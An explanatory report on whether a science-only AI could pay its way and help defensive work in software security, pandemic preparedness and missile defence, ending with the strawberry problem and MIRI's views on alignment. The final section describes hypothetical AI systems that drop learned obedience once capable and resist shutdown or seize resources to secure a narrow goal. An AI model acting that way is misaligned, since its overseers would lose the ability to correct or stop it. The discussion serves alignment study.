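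For a rough comparison with automation, suppose AI did a tenth of the world's paid work at negligible cost. World output was $118 trillion last year, according to World Bank figures in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), and about half of that goes to workers, so AI would free about $6 trillion worth of labour a year. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent gain of that size is worth about $120 trillion today. A cancer cure would be worth two-fifths as much to the United States alone. Automating all paid work would be worth about $1,200 trillion by the same arithmetic.

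Hubinger's claim is therefore defensible if we count health at its full value and if general AI takes over only a modest part of ordinary work. It is probably wrong as a claim about measured output, and it doesn't establish who would pay the developer.

### What customers pay for now

Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion, but about $94 billion of its costs came from a rise in the value of notes that convert into its shares. Its operating loss, which excludes that rise, was $693 million in the first half of the year, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), and $567 million in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI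 Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

OpenAI's figures are less certain because it is still a private company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an unnamed source for third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, compared with about $17 billion at Anthropic, and warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. Reports of OpenAI's annual recurring revenue conflict. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put it at nearly $70 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) gives $50 billion for the end of November and says it had barely changed in two months. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but the lower figure fits better with a $10 billion quarter.

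Very little of this money seems to come from science. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (2025) used software to classify about a million conversations from consumer accounts. Nearly 80% were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing, and only about 4% were about programming. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Claude's users are more technical. In the *Anthropic Economic Index* of September 2025, coding made up 36% of conversations in the Claude app, education about 12% and science about 7%.

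Those studies are over a year old and measure use, not spending. But the companies' newer plans also involve working closely with people. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI has introduced agents that talk to a business's potential customers. Anthropic wants Claude to become millions of autonomous collaborators on assignments that last for weeks (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). To do such work, a collaborator has to know what its colleagues would want when they haven't said so.

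### Is coding a technical market?

Coding looks like the best chance for a science-only AI to earn this kind of money. Claude's coding tool helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI in sales, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by PYMNTS, and the product is entirely technical. But much of any coding assistant's value comes from guessing what users want. For example, a request to make a checkout page less confusing doesn't come with an automated test.

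Some programming tasks have a built-in test, such as making a program faster without changing its output, or translating it from an old language into a new one. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, writes many versions of a program and keeps the ones that score best. It found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. A saving of that size would be worth $350 million a year to a company that spends $50 billion a year on computing. AlphaEvolve relies on general language models to write its programs, but the scheduling problem contains no information about what anyone thinks.

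A developer could try to reach the rest of the market with an arrangement like Drexler's, in which a general assistant turns the customer's request into exact requirements and a science-only AI writes the code. But the company that owned the assistant would have the customers, and its model could already write code. The company would pay for a second system only if the code were much better or came with a guarantee that the company couldn't offer for its own model's code.

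Chip design is a more natural market. Buyers of chip-design software write exact specifications because a mistake in a finished chip can cost millions of dollars. The two largest sellers, Synopsys and Cadence, had combined revenue of more than $10 billion in 2024. That is far less than the market for general AI, but enough to support a large company.

### Companies that sell science

Investors have put billions of dollars into companies that apply AI to science. Four of the best known are:

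| Company | Work | Funding | How it hopes to earn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | Models for designing drugs | $600 million in 2025; $5 billion announced in November 2026 | Payments from drug companies, and its own drugs |
| Xaira Therapeutics | Drug design, using methods from David Baker's laboratory | Over $1 billion at its launch in 2024 | Its own drugs |
| Lila Sciences | Automated laboratories that AI directs | About $550 million by October 2025 | Access to its laboratories and models for other companies |
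| Periodic Labs | AI and robots that search for new materials | $300 million at its launch in 2025 | Work for manufacturers, such as chip companies |

This is investors' money, and the companies still have to earn it back. That income is uncertain. In Isomorphic's first two partnerships, with Eli Lilly and Novartis in 2024, the drug companies paid $82.5 million upfront and promised up to $2.9 billion more if projects reached agreed goals, so less than 3% of the possible total was guaranteed. Lila and Periodic are also imperfect examples of the restricted design, since both build on language models.

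Software for scientists has been a small business so far. Schrödinger, which has sold programs for simulating molecules since 1990, had software revenue of about $180 million in 2024. That year, Merck sold $29.5 billion of one cancer drug, Keytruda, which is nearly as much as Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The developer of a science-only AI could therefore earn sums like those of the largest AI companies, but it would probably have to own some of the products the AI designed. It would then have to pay for trials and wait years for the results.

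### A discovery worth $500 billion

Even a successful product gives its inventor only a small part of its value. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus compared the extra profits that companies make from new technology with the total savings it brings, using US data from 1948 to 2001. Innovators kept about 2.2% of those savings. Competitors copied them, prices fell, and nearly all the benefit went to customers.

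The economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated the return to society as a whole in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). Their basic formula is:

benefit per dollar = (g / r) / s

Here *g* is yearly growth in output per person, *r* is the discount rate and *s* is the share of output spent on research. Suppose a country spends 2.7% of its output on research, and this makes output 1.8% higher from then on. At a discount rate of 5%, that permanent gain is worth 36% of one year's output, so each dollar of research returns about $13.

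This simple version credits research with all growth. Jones and Summers adjust it for delays and other kinds of investment and find it hard to get the average return below $4 per dollar spent. If they include benefits such as better health, the return can exceed $20. If we use Erdil and Barnett's estimate that research causes only a fifth of productivity growth, the simple formula still gives about $2.70. So society could be spending too little on research even if research contributes little to growth. These are average returns, though, and an additional dollar might bring less.

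Suppose a science-only AI designs a treatment that permanently reduces US cancer deaths by 1%. Murphy and Topel estimate that such a reduction would be worth about $500 billion to Americans. At Nordhaus's rate, the innovators would receive $11 billion, which the AI developer would have to share with the company that ran the trials. If the developer got a quarter, or $2.75 billion, after eight years, that would be worth about $1.3 billion today at a discount rate of 10%.

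The innovators' share makes a large difference. In a 2006 study of HIV drugs, Tomas Philipson and Anupam Jena estimated it at about 5%. The 20% in the last row is an optimistic guess for a product with an unusually strong patent.

| Innovators' share | Innovators receive | AI developer receives | Value to the developer today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | $11 billion | $2.75 billion | $1.3 billion |
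| 5% | $25 billion | $6.25 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 20% | $100 billion | $25 billion | $11.7 billion |

The last column is the most the developer could afford to spend on training and everything else if it were certain to succeed. If only one such project in ten succeeded, it could afford a tenth as much per project, or $130 million in the first row.

That would more than cover the cost of a narrow system. The final training of AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, which would have cost tens of thousands of dollars to rent, though the research behind it cost far more. A science-only AI that could work across many fields might need as much training as a leading general model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If such an AI cost $10 billion in total, its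 developer would need about eight discoveries of this size to break even at Nordhaus's rate.

### Competing with general AI

The critic who argued that useful systems need many bits of information about what people want also expects restricted systems to lose to unrestricted ones. A developer that gives up modelling people limits how useful its product can be, and its rivals have no reason to do the same. He sees two ways around this. Governments could coordinate very closely, or a single developer could get far enough ahead to sell a less useful product.

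A science-only developer also can't share its training costs with customers outside science. Suppose a general model costs $10 billion to train and earns 7% of its revenue from science, in line with science's share of Claude conversations in 2025. Its scientific customers need to cover only $700 million of that cost. A science-only developer with an equally expensive model would have to recover the whole $10 billion from the same customers. To match its rival's prices, it would have to train its model for about $700 million. That is easily enough for a protein or weather model, but it might not be enough for a broad scientific reasoner.

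A science-only AI could still compete under some conditions. It could have better data, such as data from its developer's own laboratories that isn't on the internet. It could also be cheaper to insure. Mint counted 88 risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, the first of which is that its models have behaved in misaligned ways and may do so again. The company also warns that its autonomous systems could create liabilities that insurance may not cover, as Franzen reported. If courts made developers pay for such harm, a restricted system would have an advantage, as long as insurers believed the restriction worked. Insurers would not lower its premium for the risk that it designs a toxin by mistake. Governments could also help by limiting general AI, though that would require international agreement.

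A company can survive without beating general AI. Synopsys, for example, makes a profit from products that most people wouldn't recognise. But the critic's main concern is safety, and a profitable science-only company would do little for safety if its rivals kept building general AI.

### Who could pay when the market will not?

Governments already pay for much of the research that markets neglect, including some of the work behind AI's successes. AlphaFold 2 was trained on data from an archive that then held 170,000 protein structures. The archive's curators assume that each structure would cost about $100,000 to replace, which would bring the total to $17 billion. Public funders and charities paid for most of the structures, and DeepMind could use them for free. A science-only AI that depended on similar data could cost its developer much less than it cost society.

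The United States began the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order instructs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and automated experiments into one platform for AI, with the aim of doubling the productivity of American research within ten years. The department announced more than $320 million in early funding, and 24 organisations agreed to take part, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The mission shows that a government will pay for scientific AI, but it doesn't bar that AI from modelling people.

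Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds smaller and riskier projects. In 2025 it chose to fund 12 projects, at about £500,000 each, to build "AI scientists" that plan and run experiments. It had also set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which aimed to produce AI designs with mathematical proof of their safety. That goal is closer to the reasons for wanting a science-only AI, but £59 million would not pay for a leading model.

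Foundations can fund cheaper systems. The Arc Institute, which led the development of the genome model Evo 2, depends largely on donations and released the model for anyone to use. An inventor would keep only 2.2% of the benefit to society, but that shouldn't deter a donor who cares about the whole benefit.

Buyers who make advance purchase commitments pay for results instead of research. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia, for children in poor countries. Manufacturers could earn the money only by supplying a vaccine that met a published standard. In 2022 a group of companies led by Stripe promised $925 million for removing carbon dioxide from the air.

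In the cancer example, a commitment to pay the AI developer an extra 1% of the treatment's social value would add $5 billion at launch, worth about $2.3 billion today. The discovery could then support a training cost of $3.6 billion instead of $1.3 billion, and society would still keep nearly 97% of the benefit.

Such a commitment suits a science-only AI because the buyer has to write down exactly what the product must do before anyone starts work. But the buyer pays whoever delivers first, including a company with a general AI. A funder that wanted the restricted design for its safety would have to make the restriction a condition of payment and would need some way to check that developers complied.

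## Can cyber and physical defences be built without modelling attackers?

A defender can list what an attacker is able to do, then make sure the defence survives every possible use of those abilities. A science-only AI could do this worst-case reasoning, because it takes only facts about computers or physics. A defender can also predict what an attacker will do from the attacker's aims and habits, but this requires a model of human behaviour. The AI's usefulness for defence therefore depends mostly on how much defensive work can be done with worst-case reasoning.

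### Attackers as lists of powers

Cryptographers have designed against worst-case attackers for decades. In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), Dolev and Yao analysed protocols, the fixed sequences of messages that two people exchange to share a secret. They assumed very little about how an attacker would behave. Their attacker can intercept any message on the network, start a conversation with anyone as an ordinary user, and receive messages from anyone, but can't break the encryption.

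In public-key encryption, anyone can lock a message for Bob but only Bob can unlock it. Suppose Alice locks a secret for Bob and sends it with her name on the outside. To confirm that it arrived, Bob locks the secret for whoever's name is on the message and sends it back. Zoe, an attacker, intercepts Alice's message, replaces the name with her own and passes it on. Bob follows the protocol, so he locks the secret for Zoe, who can now read it without having broken any encryption.

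Alice can prevent this by locking her name in with the secret. Dolev and Yao proved that this version is safe against any attack using Zoe's listed powers. They also found that locking the secret a second time, which looks like an improvement, makes the protocol breakable again.

Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the attacker as a "nondeterministic process", meaning something that might take any permitted step at any time, so the analysis is the same whether Zoe is a spy or a bored student. Dolev and Yao also gave efficient procedures for deciding whether certain kinds of protocol are secure, so a computer can check them. According to a textbook chapter, *The Dolev-Yao model*, virtually all later work in the field has used their attacker.

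The guarantee covers only the attacker powers on the list. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found an attack on a well-known protocol from 1978. The attacker had to be a legitimate user of the network, a case the protocol's designers had not allowed for. Experience of real attackers helps people write a better list, but they can give the finished list to an AI with no knowledge of people.

### What safety costs

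A small game shows what a defender gains and loses by ignoring the attacker's habits. Suppose a company has two warehouses and one guard, and a burglar visits one warehouse each night. If the guard is there, the burglar gets nothing. Otherwise he steals $30,000 of goods from warehouse A or $10,000 from warehouse B.

| Company's loss | Burglar visits A | Burglar visits B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | $0 | $10,000 |
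| Guard at B | $30,000 | $0 |

If the guard always stays at A, the burglar can go to B every night. The guard does better by choosing at random, staying at A with probability *p*. The average loss is then 30,000(1 − *p*) if the burglar visits A and 10,000*p* if he visits B. These are equal when *p* is 0.75, and the average loss is then $7,500 wherever the burglar goes. This is the minimax strategy, which minimises the worst possible average loss.

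The burglar gains nothing by knowing about the 75%, as long as he can't find out where the guard is tonight. His motives don't matter either, because the calculation uses only the company's own losses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player has a strategy of this kind in every finite two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose the burglar lives near B and goes there nine nights in ten. If the guard always stayed at B, the company would lose an average of $3,000 a night, which is $4,500 less than with the minimax strategy. But if the burglar notices and switches to A, the company loses $30,000 every night. Staying at B is better than the minimax strategy only if the chance that he has switched is less than one in six.

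A science-only AI could learn the burglar's habit by counting past break-ins, as it would count storms. It would have more trouble predicting when he will notice the guard and change his plans. It could use the 75% rule whenever it was unsure, but its average loss would be higher than if it understood him.

### Evidence from games

Game-playing programs have tested how far this reasoning works in practice. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

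The board game Diplomacy is a better test of the limits. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders simultaneously, and a unit usually needs support from another to take a defended place. Players normally negotiate between turns, but researchers often use a version without talking.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without any human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible moves in a turn, so one network proposes promising moves and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. The program looks for a balanced strategy among the proposed moves, then tries small changes to them to find moves that the first network missed. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA averaged a score of 78% over 26 games against top human players, after a correction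 for luck.

DORA was still far from the ideal minimax strategy. Bakhtin and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat it, and the best won 86% to 91% of their games. Other researchers later trained a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, more than 97% of the time. Von Neumann's guarantee applies to a perfect strategy, which training only approximates. This matters for security because an attacker may be able to practise against a copy of the defence.

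In the seven-player game, the main problem was the lack of human data. Bakhtin and colleagues tested one copy of a program against six copies of another, so the single copy would score about 14.3% if the two programs were equally good. SearchBot, an earlier program, had learned from human games.

| Single player | Six opponents | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
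| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% to 7.5% |
| DORA's method, starting from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA plays well among copies of itself but can't coordinate with other players. Two players attacking a third have to agree on which unit attacks and which supports. Either choice works, but only if both players make the same one. DORA settled on different conventions from the ones people use. Even two training runs of DORA produced different conventions, so more training of the same kind would probably not have led it to the human ones.

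The next program learned those conventions directly. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate human players. Their program, Diplodocus, then chose its moves to maximise

expected reward − λ × (distance from human play)

A high λ keeps a player close to what people usually do, while a low one lets it look for stronger moves. Diplodocus models the other players with a mixture of λ values but uses a low value itself, so it predicts human-like moves from them and looks for a good response. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, where each game had one program and six humans, two versions of Diplodocus had the best average scores among players with more than two games.

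Meta's Cicero played the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022) describes how it combined a language model with a planner that inferred what other players believed and intended. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

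A model of human behaviour becomes valuable when the players in a contest can also cooperate. Keeping an intruder out of a server is close to a two-player game, but managing a military alliance is more like the seven-player board game Diplomacy.

### Proving that software is secure

Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program or design meets a mathematical specification. The best-known example in security is the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. In 2009 a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein completed a proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. The proof ruled out whole classes of common flaws, and later proofs showed that seL4 can keep programs from interfering with each other.

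DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried this approach on vehicles in its HACMS programme, which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They used seL4 to separate the helicopter's critical systems from the rest. Professional hackers then got access to one part of its computer system and had six weeks to take over the others, but failed.

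The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which turns C into machine instructions) and about 600 lines of low-level code worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler, but the hardware assumption was a bigger problem. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, a family of attacks that extract secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to perform operations. The original proof did not cover timing. A proof also cannot prevent an administrator from giving a malicious program permission to read everything, and a correct kernel will then allow the program to do so.

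The other obstacle has been the labour required. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, or one for every 435 lines of code. At that rate, verifying 30 million lines, fewer than the Linux kernel contains, would take about 69,000 person-years. A capable AI could reduce this labour, as the machine-written proof of the zlib compression library suggests. Ordinary software is a very good fit for a science-only AI, because proof checking shows exactly whether a proof is correct and the work describes the attacker only as a list of capabilities. Proofs about AI systems are much harder, because nobody can yet fully specify what such systems should do.

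### Finding and repairing flaws

Most existing software will not get a complete proof soon, so defenders also need to find and fix individual flaws. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested systems that do this without human help. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results:

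| Measure | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

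All seven systems used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. Most also had language models read the code, guess where a flaw was and write an input to trigger it. Other models then proposed a repair. The system rebuilt the program, checked that the input no longer caused a crash, and usually ran the program's ordinary tests.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined the code and records of all seven systems. Under ideal conditions, ordinary fuzzing alone could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and a general coding agent could repair 33 when given the input that triggered each one. The final ranking depended heavily on reliability, since the second- and third-placed systems both stopped working partway through. Several of the paper's authors come from Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but their finding that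 the team's main advantage was a system that kept running does little to promote its technology.

Crashes can be detected automatically and used to score the AI's work, so this task also suits a science-only AI. But when Zhang and colleagues ran their own repair tests, two people had to review the results because some wrong repairs passed every automatic check. The contest used language models from 2025, and newer ones are better at this. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated highly serious.

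Finding flaws faster helps only if people install the fixes. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already in use by attackers, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully fix them rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organisation had 50% more of them to fix. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) adds that organisations patched more than before and still fell behind. An AI that only finds more flaws could make that backlog longer.

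Memory-safe programming languages can remove many flaws at once. Programs in C can accidentally read or write memory they should not touch, and Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70% of serious flaws in major products to such errors. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors through automatic checks. Google began writing new Android code in memory-safe languages, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

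Most of the world's older C code is still in use because rewriting it is slow and expensive. In 2024 DARPA started a programme to translate C into Rust automatically. A science-only AI could do this well, since it can compare the old and new programs on the same inputs. But Rust's memory safety doesn't prevent other kinds of mistakes. Log4Shell, one of the worst flaws of recent years, was in a program written in Java, which is also memory-safe.

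### Attacks through people

Attackers can also bypass the software by deceiving the people who use it. Of the more than 22,000 breaches in Verizon's report, 62% involved a human element, which includes mistakes as well as deception. Excluding breaches that began with an insider's error or misuse, 31% started with a software flaw, 16% with phishing (fake messages), 13% with stolen or guessed credentials and 6% with pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to win someone's trust.

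Software flaws have only recently become the most common way for attackers to break in. Verizon interprets this as a shift "from tricking people to exploiting systems", which would make technical defences more valuable. But Security Point Break attributes part of the change to a new way of counting credential abuse. Also, if a science-only AI closed most of the technical routes, attackers would have a strong reason to go back to deceiving people.

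Some of that deception can be prevented technically. A hardware security key proves a person's identity to a website, but it works only with the website's real address, so it won't work on a fake login page even if the user is fooled. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring these keys in early 2017. The designers assume that people will be fooled, so they don't have to know which tricks work. But an attacker can still phone the help desk and persuade someone to register a new key.

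The XZ Utils backdoor is a harder case. XZ Utils is a free compression tool that most versions of Linux include. A single volunteer had maintained it for years. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements, while other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that the maintainer was too slow. Jia Tan gradually became a trusted co-maintainer, and in early 2024 released versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker into many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

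Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) explains that open-source communities had traditionally assumed that all contributors meant well. A worst-case designer would check every change as if an enemy had written it. A science-only AI could do much of that checking, such as confirming that a released program matches its published source code and investigating any unexplained delays in each new version. Freund found the backdoor through this kind of technical clue, without suspecting anyone.

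But it could not have noticed in 2022 that the complaints looked coordinated, or that a tired volunteer was giving control to a stranger. Treating everyone as an enemy also has a drawback, as in the warehouse game. Volunteer projects depend on newcomers nobody has met, and many of them would leave if each small change needed months of scrutiny.

### Defences against any pathogen

Some physical defences work much like Dolev and Yao's protocols. An attacker who can design any virus might defeat a vaccine made in advance by changing the proteins it targets. But any airborne virus still has to travel in small particles, and ultraviolet light can damage its genetic material. Defences that rely on these facts are called pathogen-agnostic because they work without anyone knowing which pathogen is coming.

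The Wells–Riley equation estimates the risk of catching an airborne disease in a shared room:

P = 1 − e^(−Iqbt/Q)

Here *I* is the number of infectious people, *q* is the number of infectious doses each gives off per hour, *b* is the volume of air a person breathes per hour, *t* is the time in hours and *Q* is the volume of clean air supplied per hour. Suppose one infectious person gives off 20 doses an hour in a room of 200 cubic metres, and the others each breathe half a cubic metre an hour for eight hours. If clean air replaces the room's air once an hour, each person's risk is 33%. At five times an hour, the rate US health authorities have recommended since 2023, the risk falls to about 8%. The calculation doesn't depend on who released the virus or why.

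| Defence | How it works | Evidence | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtration | Traps particles as air passes through | High-grade (HEPA) filters catch at least 99.97% of the particles that are hardest to trap | Common in hospitals and aircraft; patchy in schools and offices |
| Far-UVC light | Damages microbes, but barely penetrates skin | In a 2022 test in a room-sized chamber, it removed about 98% of airborne bacteria within five minutes | Rare |
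| Respirators | Filter the air that the wearer breathes | N95 masks block at least 95% of test particles if they fit | Common in some jobs; stockpiles are often small |
| Metagenomic monitoring | Reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage | Can reveal viruses that nobody was looking for; costly when a virus is rare | Mostly pilot projects |

Good laboratory results don't always lead to less illness. In a randomised trial published in 2025, far-UVC lamps in the shared spaces of Canadian nursing homes did not clearly reduce respiratory infections. Residents may have caught the infections in other rooms. Researchers also haven't settled how much ozone the lamps produce or how much it matters.

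A science-only AI could help most with metagenomic monitoring. If one genetic fragment in ten million comes from a new virus, a sample of a billion fragments contains about 100 of them. Identifying these fragments and detecting that they are becoming more common is a problem in biology and statistics. Designing better lamps and more comfortable respirators is ordinary engineering.

These defences still face the adoption gap. In March 2020 the United States had about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators that officials thought a severe pandemic might require. Building owners have to pay for clean air years before an attack that may never happen. The guarantee also has limits, as Dolev and Yao's does. Air filters don't stop a disease that spreads through food or mosquitoes, so people still have to decide which routes to defend.

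### Missiles and deterrence

Missile defence looks like a purely physical problem, since an interceptor has to hit an object whose path obeys Newton's laws. Missile defence works well against simple weapons. Israel says its Iron Dome destroys about 90% of the short-range rockets it tries to intercept. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles, and these have succeeded in just over half of their tests.

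If each interceptor had an independent 55% chance of success, firing four at a warhead would stop it 96% of the time. The 44 interceptors could then deal with 11 warheads. But the attacker can add decoys. Space has no air to slow a light object, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If an attacker sends ten warheads and ten convincing balloons, the defender has 20 targets and needs 80 interceptors. The four shots are also less independent than the calculation assumes, because a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the others.

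A science-only AI could design better sensors for telling decoy balloons from warheads. It could also work out the best way to divide interceptors among targets against a worst-case attacker, but it might find that no affordable defence is good enough. Whether a limited defence is worth buying depends on what the opponent will do in response. They might give up on missiles, build more of them or put a weapon on a ship.

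Deterrence depends even more on the opponent's mind. Suppose a government would gain *G* from an attack that goes unpunished and lose *L* if its victim retaliates, and it believes that the chance of retaliation is *c*. If it simply weighs the two, it will hold back when

c > G / (G + L)

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 100, a 9% chance of retaliation is enough to deter the government. If the government wants the prize ten times as much, the chance has to be above 50%. All three quantities depend on what the opponent values and believes. In the warehouse game, the guard could work out a safe strategy from their own losses, without knowing the burglar's motives. Deterrence has no equivalent strategy, because a threat fails if the opponent doesn't believe it or doesn't mind the punishment.

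Even a purely defensive project can be dangerous if the opponent misreads it. A country that builds a missile shield might seem to be preparing to strike first and then block the retaliation. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Engineers could not have predicted from technical knowledge alone how Moscow would interpret American interceptors. A science-only AI could still help with the technical parts of deterrence, such as making submarines quieter, but people would have to decide what to threaten and how to communicate it.

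### How much attacker modelling each task needs

The ratings below are rough judgements about the AI's share of the work, assuming that people choose what to protect.

| Defensive task | What the defender has to know about attackers | Modelling needed |
|---|---|---|
| Designing protocols | A list of their powers | Almost none |
| Verifying software, or rewriting it in a memory-safe language | A list of their powers | Almost none |
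| Air filtration, far-UVC and respirators | Which routes of infection to block | Almost none |
| Finding and repairing software flaws | Nothing to find a flaw; something to decide which to fix first | Low |
| Metagenomic monitoring | Little, unless they try to hide the outbreak | Low |
| Preventing phishing with security keys | That they will sometimes fool people | Low |
| Missile defence | How they will respond to the defence | Medium |
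| Spotting infiltrators such as Jia Tan | How a dishonest person behaves compared with an honest one | High |
| Deterrence and alliances | What they want, fear and believe | Very high |

A science-only AI could therefore do a lot for computer security and pandemic defence, but it would give poor advice on strategy. These defences would reduce the damage from a hostile AI, though they might not stop anyone from building one.

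The knowledge behind many of these defences can also help an attacker. In the AI Cyber Challenge, systems proved that a flaw was real by producing an input that triggered it, which is often the first step towards an attack. Zhang and colleagues report that one system produced more than 1,200 such inputs for a single flaw. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and organisations that take 43 days to install the repair are exposed in the meantime.

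Keeping human models out of the AI does little to prevent this kind of misuse, because a criminal can supply their own understanding of people. Developers would also need to restrict who can use the system or withhold dangerous technical knowledge, as Evo 2's developers did with viruses. Withholding that knowledge is easier for some defences than others. An AI can design a better air filter without learning how to make a virus more infectious, but an AI that can find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

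## What do molecular nanotechnology and the strawberry problem test?

Verified software and better air filters improve on things people already know how to make, but a science-only AI might also have to invent things nobody knows how to make. Two examples often come up in discussions of this. Molecular nanotechnology is hypothetical manufacturing that builds objects by placing molecules with atomic precision. Hubinger lists nanotechnology among the problems that could make a science-only AI worth having. The strawberry problem is a thought experiment about getting an AI to do one very difficult piece of engineering and then stop.

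### Two strawberries and nothing else

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), devised the strawberry problem. An AI has to put two strawberries on a plate and then do nothing else. The strawberries have to be identical down to the cellular level, but not the molecular level. In the interview transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (MIRI, 2018), he says the task would require the AI to invent its own biotechnology but raises no deep moral question. He thinks it contains at least 90% of the difficulty of alignment.

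In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, divides the problem into three parts. He writes that copying a strawberry cell by cell requires capability, getting the AI to make strawberries and not something else requires direction, and getting it to do nothing else requires restraint. That restraint could come from an AI that accepts correction from people or from one that closely shares their idea of what counts as doing nothing.

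The capability is far beyond present biology. A strawberry with a volume of 20 cubic centimetres and cells a tenth of a millimetre across contains about 20 million cells. Genetically identical plants don't produce identical fruit, because small random differences affect where each cell ends up. Even a process that got each cell right 99.9999% of the time would make about 20 mistakes per strawberry, so the AI would need a way to find and correct them. Something similar occurs naturally on a small scale in the worm *C. elegans*. Nearly every adult hermaphrodite has the same 959 body cells, but a strawberry has about 20,000 times as many.

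A science-only AI could understand the goal, which can be stated using only biology. Soares worries instead about directing the AI, because he expects its abilities to carry over from training to new situations better than its goals do. An AI might learn to follow instructions and let people switch it off in many simulated games, then stop doing both once it could reshape the real world. Keeping models of humans out of the AI doesn't solve this problem.

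Restraint is difficult because an AI that cares only about strawberries has reasons to do much more than grow two. Yudkowsky suggests that it might build other superintelligences, prevent people from shutting it down, or put fortresses around the plate to make success slightly more certain.

### How much alignment is enough?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI uses "strawberry alignment" to mean the ability to use a powerful AI safely for a limited task of this kind. He distinguishes it from alignment with everything people value. His example of that broader goal is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. An AI that pursued it would need to understand people extremely well, much better than an AI that copied strawberries would.

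Bensinger thinks strawberry alignment is vastly easier than aligning an AI with all human values, and close in difficulty and kind to what a pivotal act would require. The strawberry problem and a pivotal act both involve a limited physical task, very hard engineering and few human values. He expects the first developers of general AI to have between a few months and a few years before someone else builds a dangerous one, which he considers far too little time to align an AI with all human values. If they could end the acute risk period first, they could take their time over that work. But strawberry alignment is more brittle, because it works only if people choose the tasks and procedures carefully.

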